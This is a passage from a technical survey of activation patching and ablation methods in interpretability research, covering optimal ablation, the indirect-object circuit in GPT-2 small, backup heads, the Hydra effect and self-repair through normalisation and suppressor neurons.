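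If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of the right answer in the normal run, the noisy run and the run with state $h$ restored, then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

The indirect effect here is the part of the subject's influence that the restored state can carry by itself. This differs from a component's own indirect effect, which comes from how later components respond to it.

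Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at layer 15 and the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs, though attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues then repeated the restoration while keeping later MLP layers at that token frozen at their noisy values. This removed the effect of restoring states in the lowest layers but preserved most of the effect in higher layers. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

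In this experiment, noise damages the input, and the score measures how much restoring a state undoes the damage. This tests whether the state is enough to recover the answer, whereas ablation tests whether the model needs it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two tests are not symmetric. For example, if two layers hold the same fact, restoring either may recover the answer, while ablating only one may do no harm.

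Noise can also disrupt more than intended. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared noise with replacing tokens by other ordinary tokens, on sentences where the model has to supply one of two names. Some heads normally copy the right name to the end of the sentence. With noise, these heads attended almost as much to the wrong name (0.21) as to the right one (0.26). Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention brought it nearly back to normal after token replacement, but not after noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as hiding the information.

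*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the causal tracing experiment with the suggested settings and found that the pattern was less stable for individual facts than on average. Many facts did not show the clear division between an early MLP site and a late attention site.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well the model could do on a task without the component if nothing else about the model changed. They require the replacement to contain no information about the current input, which rules out adding noise to the original value. They distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information the component would have supplied. Spoofing is damage from false information in the replacement, which can make the network process one input as if it were another, or combine contradictory signals into activations that never occur in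 training.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two inputs, each with its own label, and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 if $L$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output for the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

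To keep spoofing as small as possible, optimal ablation uses the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x; v),\, M(x)\big)$$

The argument that this is the canonical choice takes only a few steps. Let $g(v)$ be the expected loss when the constant $v$ replaces the component's output. Zero and mean ablation each give $g$ at one particular value. Resample ablation draws the value at random, independently of the current input, so its score is an average of $g$ over many values. An average cannot be lower than the minimum, and therefore

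$$\Delta_{\text{optimal}} = g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}_{v}\,[g(v)] = \Delta_{\text{other}}$$

for every method whose replacement is independent of the input. All of these methods remove the same information, so Li and Janson attribute the whole excess of any other method's score to spoofing.

No formula gives the constant $a^*$ for a real network, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the component's average output and stopping when the loss no longer improves much. For a head, the constant replaces the smaller vector that the head produces before the output matrix, so that it cannot write to parts of the residual stream that the head cannot reach.

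Researchers scored the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on sentences that must be completed with one of two names. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, so little changes apart from the information about the names.

| Ablation | Average score $\Delta$ | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
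|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation's low average score follows partly from its definition, so its ranking of components is better evidence. That ranking was the closest to counterfactual ablation's, and optimal ablation doesn't require the matched pairs of sentences that counterfactual ablation does. For the median component, the score under optimal ablation was 89% of the score under counterfactual ablation, but the averages differ by a factor of eight, so a minority of components must account for most of that gap.

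Li and Janson next used optimal ablation to search for circuits. They treated GPT-2 small as a graph of 32,491 connections and trained both a probability of keeping each connection and the constants that replace the outputs carried by removed connections. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit for the names task had 32% lower loss than the best one found with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. The proof does not guarantee the improvement over counterfactual ablation, because a counterfactual replacement still depends on the input.

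Li and Janson also looked at two circuits that other researchers had found by hand, one for the names task and one for completing a range of years. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had 29% and 42% lower loss than the hand-found ones. Under the other methods, smaller circuits had 70–85% lower loss than the hand-found ones. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the other methods exaggerate the damage from leaving components out. That seems plausible, but only if the hand-found circuits were nearly right.

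Their version of causal tracing replaces the subject's token embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise. They trained the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6% on intact prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant, so the noise had left some information about the subject in place. With the constant, restoring the attention outputs of layers 30–34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15–23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

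The important layers stand out much more clearly here. But a separate constant was trained for each component to make restoring that component work as well as possible. This training could inflate the highest scores, but it can't easily explain why the middle layers' scores fell.

### What the best constant can miss

The proof shows that optimal ablation gives the lowest score among methods that remove all information about the input, but not that the lowest score is the right one. Li and Janson acknowledge that they have no exact definition of importance and that there may be no rigorous way to choose one measure as canonical.

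A constant chosen to minimise loss can understate a component's importance because it can replace the component well on common inputs. Suppose that, in the two-label classifier above, we can choose a constant to produce any pair of label probabilities. If both inputs are equally common, the best constant gives each label a probability of 0.5 and the component scores 0.69. If 90% of the inputs are of one kind, the best constant gives their label a probability of 0.9 and the score falls to 0.33. At 99%, the score is 0.06. The component does the same job in all three cases, so an optimal ablation score is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of inputs used to compute it. Mean and resample scores also depend on that mix, but of the three methods, only optimal ablation chooses its replacement to minimise the loss.

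Li and Janson concede that the constants might also switch on a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because a network would waste capacity by keeping spare mechanisms. As a check, they fitted constants to random circuits of similar size. The average loss on the names task was 2.72 for the random circuits and 0.18 for the optimised one. So constants cannot produce the behaviour from arbitrary connections, but they might still improve a circuit that is already nearly adequate. The check also used only 200 rounds of training instead of the usual 10,000, although a smaller test found that further training helped random circuits little.

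For an engineer pruning a model, the right replacement value is the one the finished model will use. If she deletes a head's weights, its output becomes zero, so the zero-ablation score predicts the damage. But she can also store one vector for each deleted head, which takes almost no memory, and add it to the residual stream in the head's place. The optimal-ablation score is then the better guide, and a head that always outputs the same vector can be deleted without damaging the model.

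### Replacing the attention pattern

An experimenter can also replace only part of what a head does. In *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, Thornton (2026) kept the vectors that a head moves between positions but replaced its attention weights with a fixed pattern, in which the weight on an earlier token depends only on how far back the token is.

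To find suitable heads, Thornton averaged each head's attention matrix over a few texts and made it symmetric. If $R$ is the resulting matrix and $\pi_g$ shifts all positions by $g$ places, wrapping round at the end, then $\pi_g R - R\pi_g$ is zero for every shift when the weights depend only on the circular distance between positions. He divided the average size of this difference by the size for a random matrix to get each head's score. Heads scoring below 0.5 count as positional and heads above 0.9 as content heads. GPT-2 small has seven positional heads, 124 content heads and 13 in between.

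Replacing the patterns of all seven positional heads raised perplexity by 2.5%, mostly because of one head close to the threshold. Replacing the other six together raised it by 0.3%. Giving seven content heads a uniform pattern raised perplexity by 89%, but giving them their own average patterns did not raise it. Content heads can therefore also use a fixed pattern, but it needs a separate weight for every pair of positions instead of one weight per distance.

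Thornton then scored all 144 heads by zero ablation, as Michel and colleagues had done. The 20 heads whose deletion hurt performance least included none of the 20 with the most positional patterns. He gives the overlap expected by chance as 20.8%, but for two random sets of 20 heads out of 144 it is 13.9%, or about three heads. Two such sets would have no overlap about 4% of the time. The correlation over all the heads is stronger evidence. Deleting heads with more positional patterns tended to hurt performance more (a rank correlation of −0.40 between the symmetry measure and ablation importance).

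If a head always attends to the previous token, its attention pattern never changes, so replacing the pattern with a fixed one loses nothing. The head's output still varies, because it carries forward information about whichever token came before. Deleting the head removes that information, so it can hurt the model's performance much more than replacing the pattern does.

Deleting the 20 heads least harmful to delete even lowered perplexity by 4.7% on eight short test texts, whereas deleting 20 random heads more than tripled it. But on three text-classification tasks, deleting the same 20 least harmful heads lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points, while replacing the seven positional patterns kept accuracy within 0.6 points of the original on all three.

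## The heads that name the indirect object in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson took their names task, and one of the hand-found circuits they tested, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In that paper, Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. They found that 26 of the model's 144 heads are mainly responsible for this behavior, and sorted them into seven classes. The circuit has since become a standard test case for importance scores, partly because simple scores are misleading for some of its heads.

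### The task and the contrasting prompts

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. To complete any of them correctly, it is enough to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The paper measures performance by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

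The logit difference leaves out every word in the vocabulary except the two names. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model's accuracy on the task is 79.7%, probably because other words are sometimes more probable than both names.

The team also used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the sentence has no right answer. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over these three-name prompts from the same template, because an average over the original sentences would still have contained information about the repeated name.

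### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on a contrasting prompt and records the output. The third run repeats the second but replaces one head's output with its stored value from the first. Everything after that head is recomputed, so the change in the logit difference between the second and third runs is the head's total effect for this pair of prompts.

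A head's total effect does not show whether the head writes the answer or steers another head's attention. For example, if a writer head adds 3 to the logit difference only when a steering head sends it a signal, corrupting either head lowers the logit difference by 3, so both have the same total effect.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. It changes only the route from a chosen sender head to a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits, or one of the inputs to a later head. A head has three such inputs: it compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to set its attention weights, and it uses those weights to add up the values. The method takes four runs:

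1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from step 1 and freezing every other head at its output from step 2. Let the MLP layers and the normalisation recompute, and record the value that the receiver would take.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

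In the imaginary model, corrupting the steering head's route to the logits changes nothing, because the writer stays frozen in step 3. Corrupting the steering head's route to the writer's query lowers the logit difference by 3, and so does corrupting the writer's route to the logits. The MLP layers recompute, so a "direct" effect measured this way includes routes through them. Direct logit attribution leaves those routes out.

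### Working back from the answer

Wang and colleagues began at the output, patching the path from each head to the logits at the last position. Only a few late heads had a large effect. Corrupting the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit (a correlation above 0.81). To test whether they copy names in general, the team calculated what each of these heads would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-ranked tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

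Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found four: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Corrupting the effect of all four on those queries at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". They called these S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject of the sentence.

An S-inhibition head could reduce the name movers' attention to the word "John" or to the place where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by activation patching, replacing the four heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, for example, reverses the position signal but leaves the word signal the same.

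| Position signal | Original word signal | Word signal from a random name | Reversed word signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Reversed | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

The logit difference is roughly $2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{word}}$, where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $s_{\text{word}}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the word. Heads in earlier layers supply the position. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in their outputs from sentences where only the repeated name was changed had less than 8% of that effect.

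The table below lists all seven classes. Its last column gives the circuit's logit difference after a whole class is removed, with every head outside the circuit already ablated. The study's appendix, which lists these values, gives 2.62 for the intact circuit.

| Class | Heads | Function | Logit difference without the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the next position | 1.31 |
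| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" | 0.24 |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit | 4.07 |
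| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names once the name movers are gone | Not given |

Removing the three heads that write the answer does less damage than removing any of the four classes that only pass information to them.

### Harmful heads and hidden backups

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the logits of those names, which works against the task. After 11.10 had been removed from the circuit, removing 10.7 raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07.

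A ranking by signed effect puts these two heads at the bottom, as the first ones to delete, while a ranking by absolute effect puts them near the top. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge. The training loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so slightly lowering the leading candidate's logit may reduce the total loss over the training text, even though it always lowers the score on sentences with an obvious answer. If so, deleting the heads would improve performance on this task and harm it on others. The heads are also active outside this task. On random token sequences that repeat, the name movers and most of the backup heads tend to raise the logit of the correct next token, and the negative heads lower it.

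The team found the backup heads by accident. To check whether they had missed any copies of the name movers, they ablated all three together and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the ablated model then showed other heads writing "Mary" to the output, most of which had contributed only slightly before. The negative heads also lowered the logit difference less, and head 10.7 began to raise it.

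This is a serious problem for any method that scores heads one at a time in the intact model, because both groups can look unimportant. The name movers' total effect is small because other heads make up for them, and the backup heads' effect is small because the name movers are still working. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might have trained the model to tolerate missing parts, but they did not test the idea.

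The team chose eight backup heads that affected the logit difference by more than 2% after the ablation and belonged to no other class, and they describe the choice as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John".

### Corrupting and restoring

Patching can corrupt one component in a clean run, as resample ablation does, or restore one in a corrupted run, as causal tracing does. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* links corrupting a component to necessity and restoring one to sufficiency. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third.

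| How the output depends on A and B | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both (AND) | Output lost | No change |
| It needs only one (OR) | No change | Output restored |

Corrupting one component at a time finds A and B in the first arrangement and misses both in the second. Restoring does the reverse.

In the names circuit, the name movers and their backups resemble the OR arrangement, so corrupting the name movers does little damage, although restoring them in a corrupted run should bring back much of the answer. The S-inhibition heads are closer to the AND arrangement, because the answer needs both the pointer they provide and the name it points to. If a researcher restored them in a run on three unrelated names, the name movers would attend to the place where "Mary" used to be, but another name would be there, so "Mary" would not become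 a more likely answer. A ranking by corruption would therefore put the S-inhibition heads far above the name movers, while a ranking by restoration would probably put them below.

The result also depends on the contrasting prompt. If the two prompts contain the same names and differ only in who gives the drink, the S-inhibition heads alone are enough to decide the answer. Giving them reversed signals almost reversed the logit difference, from 3.55 to −3.16. In a patching study, "sufficient" therefore means enough to account for the difference in output between two particular prompts.

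### Three tests of a circuit

The backup heads made Wang and colleagues doubt that finding the heads with large effects was enough to explain the behaviour. They proposed three tests. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit (the model with every head outside the circuit ablated), $K$ a set of heads to remove, and $F$ the average logit difference. Then

$$\text{faithfulness gap} = |F(M) - F(C)|$$
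$$\text{incompleteness for } K = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|, \quad K \subseteq C$$
$$\text{minimality score of } v = |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

A faithful circuit does the task about as well as the whole model. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the model's, or 87% of it. This implies a logit difference of 3.10 for the intact circuit, but the appendix gives 2.62 (74%), and the study does not explain the discrepancy. The percentage also depends on the values used to replace the ablated heads' outputs.

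A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model uses. If a model runs two identical mechanisms side by side and needs only one, either alone would pass the test perfectly. Errors can also cancel, because $F$ is an average and because omitting a harmful head can offset omitting a helpful one. Without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, the remaining 13 heads had a gap of only 0.1, which made this cruder circuit more faithful than the full one. The test also doesn't show that attention heads do the task by themselves, because the MLP layers keep running in the circuit. Ablating all the MLP layers after the first reduced the model's logit difference to −1.1.

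**Completeness.** A complete circuit keeps behaving like the model when the same heads are removed from both. In the example of the two parallel mechanisms, removing the one in the circuit leaves the circuit with no working mechanism, while the model still has the other, so the incompleteness score is large. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the team sampled random subsets, removed whole classes, and ran a greedy search that built up sets with high scores. Random subsets and whole classes gave small scores, but the search found sets with scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes (one contained 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2), which makes it hard to tell what is missing. A good result on this test is only as convincing as the search for bad sets, since this circuit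 would have passed if the team had only sampled random subsets.

**Minimality.** In a minimal circuit, removing any head $v$ changes the logit difference for at least one choice of $K$, the set of other heads already removed. All 26 heads passed, some of them barely. Removing 9.0 or 11.9 changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after all the other name movers, backups and negative heads were removed. Because the test uses the absolute value of the change, a head can also pass if removing it raises the logit difference. With 9.9 and 10.0 gone, removing the name mover 9.6 raised it from 1.91 to 2.11. The test rules out heads that have no effect in any combination tried, but it cannot show that a head does the job its label describes.

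Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict when the model would fail. If the model discards repeated names, mentioning "Mary" a second time should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the added sentence itself was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing anything about the circuit.

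The three tests remove heads, but they don't check whether the remaining heads are connected as claimed. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, extended path patching to test these connections. They rewrite the network so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input, give the supposedly unimportant paths a different text, and measure how much the output changes. A network of two layers that each add to the residual stream has four such paths: through both layers, through only the first, through only the second, and through neither.

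They tried this on the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model, in which each of the three inputs to an induction head comes from one simple source. On their scale, 0% is no better than assuming the two induction heads do nothing, and 100% reproduces the model. Restricting one input at a time to its simple source explained between 49% and 64% of the behaviour, and restricting all three at once explained 28%. The heads evidently depend on more than the simple account includes, which a list of important heads would not have revealed.

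### Later re-examinations

The most direct challenge concerns the backup heads. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these heads do not switch on when the name movers disappear. An ablation compares two states, so it cannot distinguish a switch from a gradual response. They therefore changed the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps, from their normal values ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to their values on a matched prompt with the opposite signal ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much a later head $r$ contributed to the right answer and fitted a straight line,

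$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the ten heads that the change could reach, seven fitted the line, all with a negative slope $\gamma_r$. Their contributions rise steadily as the name movers' signal weakens, with no threshold. They behave more like the suppressor R in the small network of P, Q and R, which already counteracts P in the normal run, than like the backup Q, which stays at zero until P falls below 1.5. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope. Head 11.10 did not fit at first because it receives most of the name movers' signal through 10.7. Once the team controlled 10.7 as well, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear.

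The evidence for a gradual response is fairly good, but it covers a narrow range. Ahmad and colleagues checked the lines at points between the ones used to fit them, which shows that the response is smooth but doesn't rule out other smooth curves. They also calculated that mean ablation would fall outside the tested range on 8% of prompt pairs for head 9.9 and on 40% for head 9.6. The straight line therefore may not describe everything that happened when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers.

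Later work supports the circuit's main connection. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) used a different method on 100 prompts to rank the inputs to the name movers. The S-inhibition heads ranked first among inputs to the queries but only tenth among inputs to the keys, which matches the original claim that they act through the queries. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) used only the weights, without running any prompts, to calculate how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those a later head reads from. The highest-scoring pairs included S-inhibition head 8.10 with the queries of name mover 9.6, and 10.7 with those of 11.10, the same link that Ahmad and colleagues found by intervention.

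But almost none of the strongest overlaps with a later head's values were between two heads from the published classes, although Wang and colleagues had found that the duplicate token and induction heads act mainly on the S-inhibition heads' values. This is weak evidence against that link, because weights can show that two heads could communicate, but not whether they do on a given sentence.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) found the same division of labour in very small transformers trained on a simplified version of the task. A model with one head learned to copy the names in the prompt but gave each a probability of about 0.5. It could not both identify the right name and move it to the output, two jobs that GPT-2 small splits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers.

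In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) traced the circuit without patching, which avoided the compensation that patching can trigger. They split each head's comparison of queries and keys into 64 independent parts, kept the few that account for its attention on a given prompt, and calculated which earlier heads had written to those parts. Their traces recovered much of the known circuit and showed redundant paths that earlier studies had not reported.

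Many researchers now use the circuit as ground truth for testing other methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026) runs six automatic search methods on the task and compares the heads they find with the published classes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the three name movers and checks whether its method recovers the eight backup heads. However, some of the published classes are uncertain. The list of eight backups depends on a 2% cut-off, and Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced duplicate token head 0.10 with 0.5, which scored highest in their replication.

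The circuit's description is also public, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that OpenAI's GPT-5 can recite it when asked. An AI agent that appears to discover the circuit may therefore be remembering it. GPT-5 named the main classes of heads correctly but credited the work to Anthropic rather than to Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research.

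## Downstream layers that make up for a removed layer

McGrath and colleagues found compensation similar to that of GPT-2 small's backup heads in a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and on a less artificial task, completing ordinary factual statements. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often took over part of its effect on the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They admit that the name is not quite accurate, because sometimes only one head grows in importance, and the later layers do not make up for the whole loss.

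### Less damage than expected

The team gave every attention and MLP layer two scores for its effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token. The direct score is the layer's direct effect, and the ablation score is its total effect under resample ablation.

For most layers and prompts, the ablation score was smaller than the direct score, and outside the late layers the two barely correlated. The smaller ablation scores were unexpected, because removing a layer takes away both its own contribution and information that later layers use. The ablation score should therefore be at least as large as the direct score. If a layer adds 2 to the logit and a later layer uses its output to add another 1, removing the first layer should lower the logit by 3.

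To find out why, McGrath's team measured each layer's direct contribution to the leading token's logit, both in a normal run and with a single layer ablated. In the examples they show, attention layer 20 contributed much more after they ablated an earlier attention layer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers had been lowering the logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

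### How much of the loss comes back

Let $d^A_l$ and $d^M_l$ be the direct contributions of attention layer $l$ and MLP layer $l$ in the normal run, and $\tilde d^A_l$ and $\tilde d^M_l$ their contributions after the ablation of attention layer $k$. The compensatory effect is the sum of all the changes downstream:

$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{32}\left(\tilde d^A_l - d^A_l\right) + \sum_{l=k}^{32}\left(\tilde d^M_l - d^M_l\right)$$

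The second sum starts at $k$ because MLP layer $k$ comes after attention layer $k$. In the small network of P, Q and R, the compensatory effect of removing P equals its indirect effect, 1.75.

For each attention layer, the team fitted a straight line through the 1,209 prompts, with the layer's direct effect on one axis and the compensatory effect on the other. The slope is the share of the lost direct effect that later layers restore. It was highest at the middle layers, at about 70%. If such a layer contributes 2 to the logit, later layers restore about 1.4, so ablating it lowers the logit by only about 0.6. The slope was below 1 at every layer after the 13th, so removing these layers still lowered the logit somewhat.

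The direct effect best predicted the compensatory effect at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance across prompts. The size of the response was therefore highly predictable, but this doesn't mean that 92% of the loss was recovered. The relationship was weak in the early and last layers. Early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect because they work through later layers, while the last layers have few layers after them that could respond.

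The two sums in the formula correspond to two mechanisms. In the first, another attention layer contributes more, as in the examples with layer 20. In the second, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, late MLP layers lower the logit of whichever token is ahead, and lower it less when an ablation reduces that token's lead. They also describe this as negative feedback, although nothing flows back to the earlier layer. Attention layers accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer was early. By layer 22, the MLP layers were the better predictor of the response, and at layer 23 they accounted for almost all of it. The most regular compensation in the study therefore came mainly from weaker suppression by MLP layers, and very little of it from other attention layers contributing more.

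### Single heads on ordinary text

Whole layers are large targets, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They ran up to a million tokens from The Pile, the large collection of text used to train Pythia, and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They defined

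$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Most heads contribute a lot to only a few predictions, so Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. In every model, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. In the early layers, ablation more often made later components perform worse, as McGrath and colleagues had originally expected everywhere.

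The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. It ranged from a small fraction of the head's direct effect to more than the whole effect, in which case removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Head 20.14 of Pythia-410M often has a substantial direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to the result of ablating the head. Researchers therefore cannot correct ablation scores by assuming that repair restores a fixed share, such as 70%, of every head's contribution.

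Rushing and Nanda think that the search for circuits can still work despite this repair, because it only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components score far higher than the rest, and they stay near the top even if repair hides half of their effect. The argument is weaker for components near the cut-off, and it fails when repair is nearly complete, as it was for the three name movers in GPT-2 small.

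### Repair by normalisation

Part of the repair happens without any later head or neuron. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and MLP in each layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation and unembedding come after the last layer's heads. Ablating one of these heads should change the logit by exactly the head's direct effect, but often it does not.

The reason is that the direct reading keeps the normalisation factor $\sigma$ fixed, while ablation changes it, say to $\sigma'$. The contributions already in the stream now count for $\sigma/\sigma'$ times as much, and so does the change in the head's output. Subtracting the original logit gives

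$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

A head that supports the leading prediction tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing its output makes the stream shorter, so $\sigma'$ is smaller than $\sigma$, and the model scales up everything that remains. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10 and removing it makes $\sigma/\sigma'$ equal to 1.02, the remaining 9.5 is scaled up to 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale makes up for nearly two-fifths of the head's contribution.

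On the tokens where one last-layer head of Pythia-160M mattered most, ablating it reduced the norm of the residual stream in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been contributing to it.

Across many layers of the models, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because it covers only the top 2% of tokens, and because Rushing and Nanda counted shares below zero as 0% and shares above 100% as 100%. They note that the average could also mean that normalisation outweighs the head's direct effect in about 30% of cases. In places they describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1 and self-repair restores 0.5, with 0.3 of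 that from normalisation, then normalisation makes up for 30% of the direct effect and accounts for 60% of the self-repair.

### Neurons and heads that suppress less

Rushing and Nanda also examined which neurons in the last MLP layer produced the weaker suppression. After they ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, the neuron that offset most of the damage on a given token was usually one that had been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, a single neuron offset at least a tenth of an ablated head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined.

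The most helpful neurons differed from token to token. In the Pythia example, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. Picking the most helpful neurons after the ablation exaggerates their share of the repair. About 40% of the layer's neurons seemed to change a little, some raising the logit and others lowering it, so the top few can together contribute more than the whole layer's net repair.

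In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) give a more detailed account of one suppressor, attention head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. This head is one of the two that lower the right name's logit in the names task, and the researchers found that it does something similar on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, because words that have already appeared often come back. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. If an ablation removes the component that first predicted "love", the head has no such prediction to suppress, so the logit of "love" falls by less than it would if the head kept suppressing it.

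McDougall and colleagues first checked this account against the head's weights. If the account is right, the head should lower the logit of a token it attends to. For 85% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. The head should also attend to earlier copies of the token the model is predicting. In a simplified calculation, the head's query matched the predicted token best for 96% of the vocabulary.

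They then deleted everything in the head's direct output except this mechanism. At each position they kept only the output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of it that lowered the logits of those tokens. Let $D_{\text{kept}}$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions with this part kept, and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ the divergence with the whole direct effect replaced by its mean. The share explained is

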